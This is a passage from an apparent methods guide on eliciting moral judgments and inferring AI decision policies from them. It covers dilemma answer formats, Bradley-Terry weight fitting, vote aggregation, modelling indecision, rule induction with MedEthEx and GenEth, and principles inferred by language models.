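The finding that people and models respond to different things is less certain. With only 20 cases, the margins of error on the three human shifts overlap heavily, so their order could easily change in a larger study. The instructions told people to go with their gut feeling, which may have strengthened the effect of family and suffering. Most respondents were European and under 35.

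The pairs aren't perfectly matched either. The consequentialist hostage case mentions further crimes, which the base case does not, so it adds a benefit as well as emphasis. Every variant also pushes toward breaking the rule, and none adds a morally irrelevant detail as a control. A builder who copies the design should add such controls, along with variants that push toward following the rule.

### The answer format

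Respondents can only report preferences that the format allows. The Moral Machine asked them to choose between two crashes and gave them no way to say that a passenger's sex shouldn't matter.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how this affected the results. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two question formats. For instance, one group had to choose whether cars should be programmed to save men or women, and 87.7% chose women. The other group could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9% did. Equal treatment was the most popular answer on every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

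Awad and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, replied that the wording favoured the new equality option, which was the only one of the three without the word "kill". They pointed out that one could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, though 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

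The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data in a third format. After 13 choices, players could set a slider for each feature, where the midpoint meant that the feature shouldn't count. Each slider started at the position implied by the player's own choices, and 585,531 people moved at least one. Most of the results matched the forced choices. Preferences for saving more lives and younger people remained strong, and the midpoint was the most common setting for gender and fitness, which had mattered little in the game. The exception was social status, where the players' choices had favoured people of high status but the most common slider setting was to treat everyone equally.

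The results for gender can be reconciled, because a slight preference can produce a lopsided vote when a question mentions only gender, yet matter very little when the number of lives also differs. The results for status are a more serious problem. A policy fitted to the players' choices would have favoured executives over homeless people, which many of the same players apparently did not want. The results for age remain unresolved. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, whereas most slider users favoured the young. The slider users had volunteered for a game and had just made a series of forced choices, so neither format clearly shows what people really think.

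More options can also hide a preference. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) describes a pilot in which models could favour themselves, favour someone else or choose a balanced option. Every model chose the balanced option every time. The researchers then switched to two-option questions, such as whether a friend who has $100 should keep it all or donate it all. This forced the models to choose between the extremes, but few people would face the choice in that form.

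Ratings record how strongly someone prefers an option, which is part of what Lazar and Klein found missing from the Moral Machine. But one person's 7 out of 10 may be another person's 5. Free text can reveal respondents' reasons and lets them question the facts or propose something the builder hadn't thought of. But someone has to sort the answers, and that person's judgement affects the data. A sensible compromise is to run a small pilot with free text and turn the common replies into fixed options. Some formats also let people say they can't decide, which affects how a researcher should infer weights from the answers.

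### From two options to four

Choi and colleagues studied what happens when people can avoid the original choice. They took 307 two-option dilemmas and added two options to each. One was a compromise that keeps something important from both sides. The other was a "reframed" option that changes the problem by bringing in a new principle, a new person or a longer-term view. In Maria's case, the compromise might be to tell her tonight, once a nurse is sitting with her. The reframed option might be to ask her how and when she wants to hear her results.

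Thirty-one people took part, with different people answering the two-option and four-option versions. Five people voted on each dilemma. In the four-option version, the two new options won in 61% of the dilemmas, with the compromise winning in about 36% and the reframed option in 25%.

This shift is smaller than it may seem, because two of the four options were new and people choosing at random would have picked a new one half the time. The compromise beat the 25% expected by chance, but the reframed option did not. Compromise was also unpopular in the dilemmas about safety and security, where people and models usually preferred one of the original options. Since the study didn't require anyone to answer both versions, the figures show how the groups differed but not how many individuals would have changed their minds.

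The 15 language models chose a new option about 60% of the time, almost exactly as often as people did. But the models' rate differed greatly by who had written the options. People had written the new options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 had written them for the other 143. The models chose the new options 41% of the time when a person had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. Human respondents chose them at nearly the same rate in both groups, 60% and 62%.

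The two groups contained different dilemmas, so authorship may not be the whole cause. But GPT-5 had worded or reworded the two original options in every dilemma. Where people had written the new options, the models were choosing between GPT-5's prose and a person's, so style may have affected their choices. It is safest to have one author write all the options in a case, or one editor rewrite them all.

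The values behind the choices changed too. Choi and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, label the values that each option represents. In the dilemmas based on films, wisdom's share of the values in the options people chose rose by 5.8 percentage points when the new options were available. Freedom's share fell by less than one point for people, but by 4 to 8 points for the seven models compared. Some of this follows from the labels, since a careful compromise is likely to be labelled as wise whoever chooses it, so the rise doesn't show that people cared more about wisdom because they had four options.

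Two-option cases show which value people give up when forced to choose, as a machine sometimes is, while four-option cases show whether they would still give one up if an acceptable compromise were available. The builder of a policy for a hospital assistant needs both kinds of answer, and can get them by giving each version to a separate random group. If people clearly prefer a feasible compromise, the assistant should look for it first and use the two-option answers only when it isn't available.

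### Accepting a case

Before a case enters the dataset, someone who didn't write it should check four things.

- **Do annotators agree on which values conflict?** Two people label the conflict separately, and an expert settles any disagreement, as Hao and colleagues did when checking whether their conflicts were clear. Agreement can't be taken for granted. In the MoralChoice cases that Sauter and Schirmer started from, annotators agreed that exactly one action broke the intended rule in only 544 of 680.

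- **Are the options feasible?** Choi and colleagues asked whether each new option fitted the story's limits on time, money and law, and whether the other people involved could realistically be expected to cooperate. The original options need the same check. Telling Maria with a nurse present is feasible only if a nurse is on duty.

- **Do the facts suffice?** A few test readers answer the case, then say what they assumed and how likely they thought each outcome was. If two readers chose differently because one believed the scan might be wrong, the case needs another sentence.

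- **Is the story unlikely to be in a model's training text?** Trolley problems and famous novels fail this check at once. For other cases, the builder can search for distinctive phrases online and ask a model to continue the story from its opening lines. Passing both tests is only weak evidence. All but one of the models that Sauter and Schirmer tested had training data that ran past MoralChoice's publication, and although they found no widespread online discussion of its cases, the models could still have seen the dataset itself. New cases that the builder never publishes are safer.

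## Inferring weights from choices

The usual way to infer a policy from people's answers is to assume that they choose as if they were adding up points. Each feature has a weight, and an option's score is the weighted sum of its features. The option with the higher score usually wins, and it wins more reliably the further ahead it is:

> chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

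Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. The chance never reaches 100%, so the model allows for people who waver. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, and fitting its weights is a form of logistic regression. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied the same formula to choices from the Moral Machine. The study found that people took longer over cases where the fitted scores were close, which suggests that the gap between scores reflects how hard a choice feels.

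### A worked fit

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher collects 100 choices between kidney patients who are alike except that one has dependants, and 73 favour the patient with dependants. The researcher inverts the formula to find the weight that predicts this share, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. The weight for having dependants is therefore ln(73/27), or about 1.0. In another 100 choices, the patients differ only by ten years in age, and 88 favour the younger one. The weight for being ten years younger is ln(88/12), or about 2.0.

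None of these cases set youth against dependants, but the model can predict the choices in a case that did. The younger patient without dependants scores 2.0 and the older patient with dependants scores 1.0. With a one-point difference, about 73% of choices should go to the younger patient.

In most real datasets several features differ at once, so a program estimates all the weights together by searching for the set that makes the recorded answers most probable. For example, a weight of 1.0 for dependants makes the split of 73 to 27 about 13 times as probable as a weight of 0.5 does. The best-fitting weights are still estimates. With 100 choices of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the dependants weight runs from about 0.6 to 1.4, and the prediction for the new case ranges from 56% to 85%.

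The weights work as exchange rates between features. In this example, having dependants counts as much as being five years younger. The weights don't measure what anyone's life is worth. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) criticised an early kidney-exchange system on this point. They wrote that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as much. The size of a weight also depends on how consistently people choose. If every weight is doubled, the exchange rates stay the same, but the model predicts more consistent choices.

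### What the prediction assumes

The 73% prediction depends on several assumptions that the 200 choices did not test.

One assumption is that the features don't interact, so that dependants count for the same amount whatever the patients' ages. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, worked out which conditions on people's choices lead to a score that adds up feature by feature. The key condition is that the effects of changing each of two features alone determine the effect of changing both.

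Real people break this condition. Cousins and colleagues reanalysed kidney-allocation choices collected by Boerstler and colleagues, using a more flexible model in which the effect of one feature can depend on another. One participant seemed to care about the years a patient would gain only if the patient had no dependants, and saw a large difference between no dependants and one but little between one and two. A standard weighted sum can't express either pattern, yet it predicted 76% of this participant's held-out choices, compared with 78% for the flexible model. Across all participants, the two kinds of model differed in accuracy by no more than about a percentage point, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would be unlikely to notice that the weighted sum misrepresented the reasoning behind the choices.

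The standard model also assumes that every year of age counts equally, just as it assumed that every dependant counts equally when it gave a patient with eight dependants a bonus of 48 years. It therefore predicts that 98% of choices will favour a patient who is twenty years younger, although the data included only ten-year age gaps.

If the choices came from many people, the figure of 73% for the new case also follows only if the respondents are so alike that one set of weights describes them all. Suppose 100 people with fixed views answered both questions. 88 favour the younger patient and 73 favour the one with dependants, but we don't know which consideration matters more to each person. At least 15 people must favour both youth and the patient without dependants, so they will choose the younger patient in the new case. The other 85 may all have to weigh one preference against another,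 so the true share choosing the younger patient could be anything from 15% to 100%.

### A model for each person

One solution is to fit separate weights for each person, but this requires each person to answer enough cases. The Moral Machine collected only about 14 answers per person, and Noothigattu and colleagues described each of its options with 23 features. Fourteen answers can't determine 23 weights, because many combinations of weights will fit the answers equally well.

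Partial pooling is a compromise between fitting each person separately and fitting everyone together. Kim and colleagues assumed that people's weights vary around the average for their group, such as their country. The program estimates the group's averages, how much its members differ, and each member's own weights at the same time. It also estimates which weights tend to go together. For example, someone who gives a high weight to saving infants may also give a high weight to saving pregnant women, so an answer about one is evidence about the other.

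Suppose a respondent answers only three cases about dependants and chooses the patient with dependants each time. Taken alone, these answers imply an infinite weight, because the odds are three to zero. If the group's average weight is 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the respondent's most probable weight is about 1.2. With a standard deviation of 2, it is about 2.2. The group average has more influence on the estimate when the group's members are more alike.

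Kim and colleagues tested the method on samples of 4 to 128 Moral Machine players. They fitted the model to each player's first eight answers and used it to predict the remaining five. The predictions improved as the number of players grew, and the partly pooled model did better than a single set of weights for everyone. Separate models for each player did not improve, because each was fitted only to that player's answers.

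Partial pooling can distort the weights inferred for people with unusual views. A respondent who ignores dependants, but has answered only a few cases about them, will get a weight for dependants that is too close to everyone else's. If a researcher later asks this person to endorse "your policy", that policy will be based partly on other people's answers.

Fitting a separate model to each person becomes practical when each has answered enough cases. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) collected 60 kidney choices per session from 404 people who each completed at least three sessions. Models fitted to one person's answers predicted that person's held-out choices better than a small language model trained on everybody's answers. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the personal models were of a different type and trained on a larger share of each person's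 data. But the result fits the general pattern that pooling helps most when each person has answered few cases.

### Letting the models vote

A set of personal models is still not a policy for a machine that serves everyone. Noothigattu and colleagues had the models vote. They used 18,254,285 Moral Machine comparisons by 1,303,778 people, and their system works in four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes, each described by features such as the number of victims, their ages and whether they were crossing legally.
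2. A program fits a set of weights to each person's answers. It uses the bell curve in place of the logistic formula above, but the two give very similar predictions.
3. The program averages everyone's weights into a single set.
4. When a dilemma arises, the machine scores each option with the average weights and picks the highest.

The models are averaged in advance because there isn't time to run all 1.3 million of them when a car is about to crash. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that averaging also removes the need to choose between voting rules. If a population's rankings follow the averaged model, the highest-scoring option will be among the winners under any rule that treats all voters and all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support.

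But a model that uses the average of people's weights can choose differently from most of those people. Suppose three people's weights for dependants are 1.5, 1.5 and −4.0. By the logistic formula, the first two would each choose the patient with dependants 82% of the time, and the third would do so 2% of the time. On average, that patient would get 55% of the votes and win. But the third person's extreme weight outweighs the two moderate ones and makes the average −0.33, so the averaged model chooses the other patient.

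Noothigattu and colleagues reported accuracy figures for how often scoring options with the average weights gives the same winner as a vote. They generated 3,000 test dilemmas and scored the options in each with the average weights. They also drew voters at random, had the voters' personal models rank the options, and counted the votes by the Borda method, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. The two winners matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

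These figures show that averaging the models gives nearly the same results as a full vote by them. They don't show that the models vote as the real people would, which the researchers couldn't test because nobody knows what all 1.3 million people would choose in a new dilemma. The figures also don't measure moral correctness. If every player had wanted to save executives before homeless people, the averaged model would have matched their vote just as well.

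The researchers acknowledged that 14 answers per person may be too few for accurate models, and that some players may have answered carelessly. They expected much of this noise to cancel out across so many people. Only random errors cancel this way. If the game's format pushes most players toward an answer they wouldn't otherwise give, as may have happened with social status, adding players will only increase the system's confidence in that answer.

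Averaging also favours majorities. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed that a minority gets its way in less than its proportionate share of disputed cases. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a different kind of average.

### Concerns about the whole policy

Everything so far assumes that people's answers to single cases contain what the researcher needs to know. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) examines what happens when they don't. In its model, a person judges a policy by several priorities at once. The person can apply some of these priorities to each case separately. For example, someone who wants each kidney to go where it adds the most years of life can compare any two patients without knowing about the others. But someone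 who wants two groups to receive proportional shares can't say who should get one kidney without knowing who gets the other kidneys.

This small example is adapted from theirs. A clinic has two kidneys to allocate. For each one, it must choose between a patient from the north of the city and a patient from the south, who are otherwise alike. Ana mainly wants each side of the city to get one kidney, but she also slightly prefers the north, where her family lives. The researcher asks her about the first kidney without mentioning the second. The fairer choice would be whichever side doesn't get the second kidney. Ana doesn't know which side that will be, so she follows her slight preference and answers "north". She answers the same way about the second kidney.

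Ana's answers are exactly those of someone who cares only about the north, so the researcher concludes that she wants both kidneys to go there. But suppose her judgement of a policy is 90% about equal shares and 10% about the proportion of kidneys that go north. By her own standards, a policy that gives each side one kidney then scores 0.95 out of 1, while the inferred policy of sending both north scores 0.10.

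Asking more questions of this kind won't help. Flanigan and Si proved that when a concern cancels out perfectly, the answers are consistent with any weight on it from zero up to, but not including, 100%, so no method of analysis can recover the weight from them.

If the cancellation is imperfect, the concern does affect the estimated weights, but the standard model misrepresents it. Suppose Ben wants 52% of kidneys to go north and 48% south. Sending every kidney south would miss his target by slightly more than sending every kidney north, so in each case he leans slightly north. The model therefore gives the north a small positive weight. A machine that always picks the higher score will then send every kidney north, although Ben wanted a nearly even split.

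These results depend on Flanigan and Si's assumption that respondents consider all the ways the other cases might turn out and favour none of them. Real respondents may have particular outcomes in mind. If Ana believes that southern patients usually lose out, she may answer "south" both times, and the researcher will infer that she prefers southerners. Her concern for fairness now affects the data, but the inferred policy is still wrong.

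As a precaution, researchers can include the background in the case, for instance by saying that the last nine kidneys went to northern patients. They can also ask about totals, such as how 100 kidneys should be divided between north and south. Flanigan and Si propose also asking people to state their priorities in words. The researcher would turn each priority into a formula for scoring whole policies, then use the answers to single cases to estimate how much each one matters. They haven't yet tried this with real respondents, and turning a phrase like "fair shares" into a formula could easily introduce errors. The method also couldn't estimate the weight of a concern that cancels out perfectly, because Ana's answers would still contain no information about it.

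### When people can't decide

Forced choices can also mislead when a single case contains everything that matters. Suppose Carl is 55 and thinks age should be irrelevant. He answers twenty cases that each pair an older patient with a younger one. In ten of them, he has a clear view for reasons other than age, and he picks the older patient in five. In the other ten, he is torn but has to answer, so he picks the patient closer to his own age, who is always the older one. He has then picked the older patient in 15 of the 20 cases. If the other features balance out, the model gives being older a weight of ln(15/5), or about 1.1. The resulting policy favours older patients for a reason that Carl would reject.

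Flanigan and Si simulated this kind of error. Their artificial respondents chose among candidates with five features. When torn, they tossed a coin, followed their top priority, or picked the candidate most like themselves. The learning algorithm treated all the answers as coming from the standard model. The inferred weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error.

These errors usually did little harm to the choices. As a share of the gap between the best and worst options, the average loss was 0.5% for coin tossing, 1.1% for following the top priority and 2.6% for favouring oneself. But in the worst possible case, the losses were 21%, 17% and 39%. A researcher who checks only average performance would miss these larger losses, which in organ allocation would fall on patients.

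Real people do seem to be torn quite often. Flanigan and Si went through Keswani and colleagues' 20 interviews about kidney allocation, looking for signs of indecision such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard. They found at least one sign in 18 of the interviews.

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what people do when they can admit to indecision. They asked two groups 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, and 83% of their answers went to the more popular patient in each pair. The 62 people in the other group could also ask for a coin toss, which they did 30% of the time.

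Researchers often drop such answers or count each as half a vote for each patient. Neither method reproduced the result from the group that had to choose. Dropping the coin tosses raised the popular patients' share to 89%, and splitting them lowered it to 77%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin tosses would have become votes for the popular patient under a forced choice, so people who ask for a coin toss are not, on the whole, indifferent.

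McElfresh and colleagues suggest several reasons for indecision. The patients may seem too similar, both may seem too deserving to turn away, or each may be better in some respect. The simplest of their models covers the first reason by giving "toss a coin" a score of its own. If d is the gap between the patients' scores and c is the score for the coin, then

> chance of asking for a coin toss = exp(c) / (exp(c) + exp(d) + exp(−d))

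With c at 1, a person asks for a coin toss 58% of the time when the patients' scores are equal and 27% of the time when they are two points apart. The researcher can estimate c along with the weights.

We can sometimes learn more from someone's indecision than from their choice. Suppose patient A has two dependants and 10 years to gain, and patient B has no dependants and 20 years to gain. If someone who cares only about these two features chooses A, we learn that each dependant is worth at least five years to them. If they say they can't decide, we learn that each dependant is worth about five.

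In Flanigan and Si's simulations, a learner that used reports of indecision needed far fewer questions than one that received only forced answers. With a moderate amount of indecision, its total error in the weights (at most 2) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. The forced-answer learner still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though its respondents behaved exactly as the standard model assumes. A learner that discarded indecisive answers did worst, with an error of 0.34. Asking respondents whether they were indifferent or conflicted made almost no difference, so a single "can't decide" option may be enough.

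The saving may be smaller in practice. The simulated respondents reported their indecision accurately, whereas real ones may use the option to avoid thinking. The learner also chose each question to be as informative as possible, and indecision may be less informative when the questions are random. When indecision was very common, forced answers sometimes worked better. The case against discarding indecisive answers is stronger, because both the simulations and the kidney experiment support it. Researchers still discard them, however. *Mind the Gap*, for example, let language models answer "equal" or "depends" but left those answers out when ranking the models' values, though it reported their frequency separately.

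### Signs that the weights are wrong

A fitting program will produce weights from almost any set of answers, so the researcher has to look for evidence that they mean something.

**Cyclic choices.** If someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can fit all three choices. This need not mean that the person is confused. Consider these patients:

| Patient | Years to gain | Dependants | Years waiting |
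|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 4 |

Someone who picks whichever patient is better on more features can consistently choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Cousins and colleagues note that some people interviewed about kidney allocation did count features this way. Flanigan and Si point out that concerns about the whole policy can also produce cycles.

Some cycles are only noise. If A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, the standard model predicts a cycle about 13% of the time, with both directions equally likely. If one cycle appears often and its reverse rarely does, a weighted sum is the wrong model for that person.

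To check whether the weights are stable, the researcher can split the answers in half at random and fit the model to each half. A weight close to zero may change sign by chance, but a large one shouldn't. If a large one does, there may be too few answers, or two features, such as youth and years to gain, may vary together so closely across the cases that the fitting program can shift weight from one to the other without fitting the answers any worse.

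The researcher should also compare early answers with late ones. If random halves of the answers agree but the early and late halves don't, the person has probably changed how they decide. One person Keswani and colleagues interviewed said that working hours shouldn't matter, then started using them as a sign of how good a patient's life would be after the transplant.

Such changes make prediction harder. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, people changed their answers to repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. The researchers also fitted a model to each of a person's sessions and measured how well those models agreed. Personal models made errors 16 percentage points more often for people below the median on both answer stability and model agreement than for people above the median on both.

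The weights can't show whether a change is an improvement. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or just been tired, and the researcher has to ask them which it was.

A model can fit its own data well and still fail on a conflict that the data didn't contain. To test for this, the researcher should hold back every case of one kind, such as all those in which one person is younger and the other has dependants, and check whether weights learned from the remaining cases predict the choices made in them. Holding back cases at random won't reveal the problem.

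In the invented example, the model predicted that 73% of choices would go to the younger patient without dependants. Suppose the researcher collects 100 such choices and only 45 go to that patient. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, even allowing for error in the weights. Perhaps people care more about dependants when the parent is older, or the respondents are too varied for a single set of weights. The researcher can add a weight for the combination of age and dependants, or fit a separate model for each person, and test again on new cases. If the predictions still fail, people may be following a conditional rule, such as "choose the younger patient unless the other has children", and the researcher will do better to look for that rule.

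## Inferring rules and written principles from choices

People can read and argue about a rule such as "choose the younger patient unless the other has children" without doing arithmetic. Researchers have inferred rules like this from choices since at least 2006. Their first programs needed only a handful of cases, but experts had to agree on the answers.

### A rule from four cases

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises on one kind of medical dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The decision depends largely on whether the refusal is fully autonomous, meaning that the patient understands the situation and isn't swayed by outside pressure or by something like pain or irrational fear.

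The program learned from four cases. The answers came from two medical ethicists' published views and from the project's own ethicist.

| Refused treatment and reason | Harm it would prevent | Gain in quality of life | Fully autonomous? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, refused on long-standing religious grounds | Severe | Large | Yes | Accept |
| Drug that eases the symptoms of a virus, refused because of false rumours | None | Small | No | Accept |
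| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, refused by a patient who denies having cancer | Some | Small | No | Try again |
| Simple surgery to remove a facial growth, refused out of depression | None | Large | No | Try again |

The learning technique is called inductive logic programming, and here it works as follows:

1. An ethicist scores both actions on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. In the antibiotic case, accepting scores −2, −2 and +2, while trying again scores +2, +2 and −1.
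2. The program subtracts one set of scores from the other. Accepting leads by −4, −4 and +3, and the program records this as an accepted choice. Swapping the two actions gives a rejected choice, with leads of +4, +4 and −3.
3. The program looks for a clause, which sets a minimum lead for each duty. The clause must let in the accepted choice and keep out every rejected one. A minimum of −4 keeps nothing out, so the program raises a minimum only when it has to. For the antibiotic case, it is enough to require a lead of 3 on autonomy. A lead of 2 would be too low, because it would also let in the wrong answers to the last two cases.
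4. The program adds clauses until they cover all the accepted choices.

The result has four clauses. Together they mean that the doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and either some harm would follow or a large benefit would be lost.

Harm and benefit each have three levels and autonomy has two, so only 18 combinations of scores are possible. The learned rule covers the 14 that were not in the training cases. Twelve of those follow from the training cases if we assume that higher stakes never weaken the reason to try again. For example, the antibiotic case combines a fully autonomous refusal with the highest stakes. If the doctor should accept that refusal, the doctor should also accept a fully autonomous refusal at the other eight combinations of harm and benefit.

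The remaining two are guesses. In both, the refusal is not fully autonomous, and treatment would prevent harm without improving the patient's quality of life. No training case had this combination. The program extended its rule to these two cases because no rejected choice contradicted the extension.

### Finding the features through dialogue

MedEthEx used duties and scales that its designers chose in advance. In *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), an ethicist builds them in dialogue with a program. The ethicist enters a case, says which action is better, and names the features that matter and how strongly each is present. If two cases have identical scores but opposite answers, the program points out the contradiction. The ethicist must then change an answer, name a feature that only one case has, or score an existing feature on a wider scale.

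In the main example, a car can take control from its driver. It should take over when the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, but not when the driver changes lanes to avoid an object. A third case, in which the driver is speeding to a hospital, adds two features, the speed limit and danger to people. After six cases, the rule has five clauses. Roughly, the car should take over to keep the driver in the lane, to prevent a collision or injury, or to stop speeding that isn't an attempt to save a life.

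The only driver in the six cases who was speeding without an excuse was far over the limit, but the program set the rule's minimum lead so low that the car would also take over from a driver one step over. A search for the most general rule will overgeneralize like this whenever no case prevents it. The five ethicists who tested GenEth's rules mostly agreed with them, but a builder should still try the rule on mild versions of each training case.

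### How people say they decide

Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. In kidney allocation, people disagree about who should get the kidney and also reach their decisions in different ways. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public, and ten of them transformed at least one patient feature before using it, often by applying a threshold. Some had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and counted waiting time only once it reached that range.

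The interviewees also combined the features differently. One looked first at the years of life a patient would gain, and considered dependants only if the years were close. Another counted three points in favour of one patient and two in favour of the other, then checked that the more important features also favoured the first patient. When a later case produced a tie, this person used only the most important feature to decide. Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered. A single rule fitted to all of someone's answers may therefore mix several rules that the person used at different times.

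When the interviewers described several strategies, many people said that giving each feature a weight came closest to what they did. But they could only say which features mattered more, not by how much.

Even a faithful copy of someone's method may not work as a policy. Suppose "close" means within five years for the person who looks at years first, and there are three patients:

| Patient | Years to gain | Dependants |
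|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0 |
| Y | 16 | 1 |
| Z | 12 | 2 |

X and Y are close, so Y wins on dependants. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X and Z are eight years apart, so X beats Z. The rule gives an answer for any two patients but not for all three.

A decision tree is a natural way to write down step-by-step rules. Each step checks one fact, such as whether a patient has any dependants, and the result leads to another check or to a choice. But when Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's kidney choices, trees predicted 83% of held-out choices correctly in one study and 79% in another, while weighted sums predicted about 90% in both.

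Cousins and colleagues' own two-stage model first learns how a person edits each feature, for instance by treating any number of dependants above zero as the same, and then adds up the edited values. Nobody knows the true method real people use, so the researchers also invented decision-makers whose methods they knew. One gave a patient a point each for gaining more years than the other patient, having any dependants and waiting more than six years, with some random noise added. The two-stage model found the jumps in score at the first dependant and at six years of waiting. A weighted sum showed neither, although its accuracy was almost as high, at 74% against 76%. A decision tree's accuracy was 68%.

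The two-stage model can't represent every method in the interviews. Like any model that adds up scores, it can't reproduce the cycle among X, Y and Z. This makes it less faithful to that person but more usable as a policy. Cousins and colleagues leave to future studies whether people understand and trust the models fitted to them.

### Principles drafted by a language model

The methods above need somebody to score each case or list its features, but a language model can work directly from the text. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reversed the idea behind Constitutional AI by starting from people's choices and having a model write the principles.

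A model sees two texts and which one a person preferred, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. A program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle separately to the training choices, and the program drops principles that rarely apply or don't help predict the choices. Finally, a model receives the surviving list and answers held-out cases. The score is the share of its answers that match the original choices.

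Findeis and colleagues tested inferred principles on choices between chatbot answers, which are mostly not moral dilemmas. They inferred the principles from 65 choices and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o predicted those choices no better with the principles than when it was just asked which answer was best. Without the principles, its choices already matched most of those in the data, so the test had little room to show an improvement. The same problem will arise with any moral cases on which a model's answers already match people's.

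They then reversed all the recorded choices, so that the worse answer counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without the principles and 66% with them, so the principles clearly carried information about the data. But each choice had only two options, so reversing every answer GPT-4o gave without the principles would have matched about 73%. A one-line instruction to pick the opposite answer might have worked at least as well as the list of principles.

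A list of principles also leaves open what to do when they conflict. For example, one principle may favour telling Maria tonight that her cancer has spread, while another favours waiting for her son. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) combined the same principles in different ways, using three collections of chatbot preferences and six language models. In one method, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In another, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time, whereas random answers would have agreed 50% of the time.

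The language model matched 64.5% of people's held-out choices, and the vote matched 60.7%. Some of the language model's accuracy may not come from the principles, because it can fill gaps in them with its own preferences, while the vote can use only what they contain. Clifford and colleagues then filtered out weak principles and had the model rewrite mediocre ones using examples where they had failed. This nearly closed the gap, with the language model at 65.5% and the vote at 64.6%, and raised agreement between the two methods to 78%.

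Different models also apply the same principle differently. When two models both rated a principle as relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time. Repeated runs of a single model agreed about 81% of the time. Anyone who publishes a set of inferred principles should therefore say which model applied them and how it combined them.

### Grouping cases by how people judged them

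In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) used a language model for a smaller part of the work. To learn which circumstances make the same action acceptable or unacceptable, they wrote 50 scenarios for each of six actions, including euthanasia, stealing and lying out of self-interest. They asked 101 people to mark scenarios with blame, support or neither. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. About 59% of the answers supported him, 18% blamed him and the rest were neutral.

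A program then took the scenarios for each action in turn, putting each scenario in the group with the most similar split of answers or starting a new group if none was close enough. It merged groups that became alike. The researchers call these groups moral contexts. A language model listed the circumstances that were common in one group and absent from the others, and the program fitted a weight to each circumstance. To judge a new scenario, the program predicts its group from its circumstances and gives that group's most common answer.

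This method matched the majority's answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models asked directly. Guessing at random among three answers would score 33%, which makes the improvement less impressive. A harder test would be to beat a program that always gives the most common answer for each action.

The readable circumstances can also be wrong. In the farmer scenario, the method recorded an "armed attacker", but the text doesn't mention a weapon or an attack. People can judge two actions alike for different reasons. For example, they might be equally forgiving of someone who steals bread for a hungry child and someone who steals documents to expose a fraud. The program would then group the two thefts together, and the language model would have to find something they had in common.

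### Rules compared with weights

Anderson and colleagues chose logical rules partly because they thought weights couldn't express how the duties relate. They were right about the simplest kind of weighted sum, where the action with the higher total always wins. No set of three weights gives the right answer in all four training cases.

But a small change solves the problem. The revised scheme gives two points for each level of harm that treatment would prevent, from zero to two levels, and one point for each level of benefit. It subtracts five points if the refusal is fully autonomous. The doctor should try again if the total is at least two. This scheme agrees with the learned rule in all 18 cases and is about as easy to read.

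The two policies differ outside those cases. Suppose the hospital adds a third level of harm, for refusals that also endanger other people. Under the weighted sum, a fully autonomous refusal with this level of harm and a large loss of benefit scores 6 + 2 − 5 = 3, so the doctor should try again. Under the learned rule, the doctor should never challenge a fully autonomous refusal. A rule can give one consideration absolute priority, whereas in a weighted sum other considerations can usually outweigh it if they are strong enough. The 18 cases cannot show which policy the ethicists intended.

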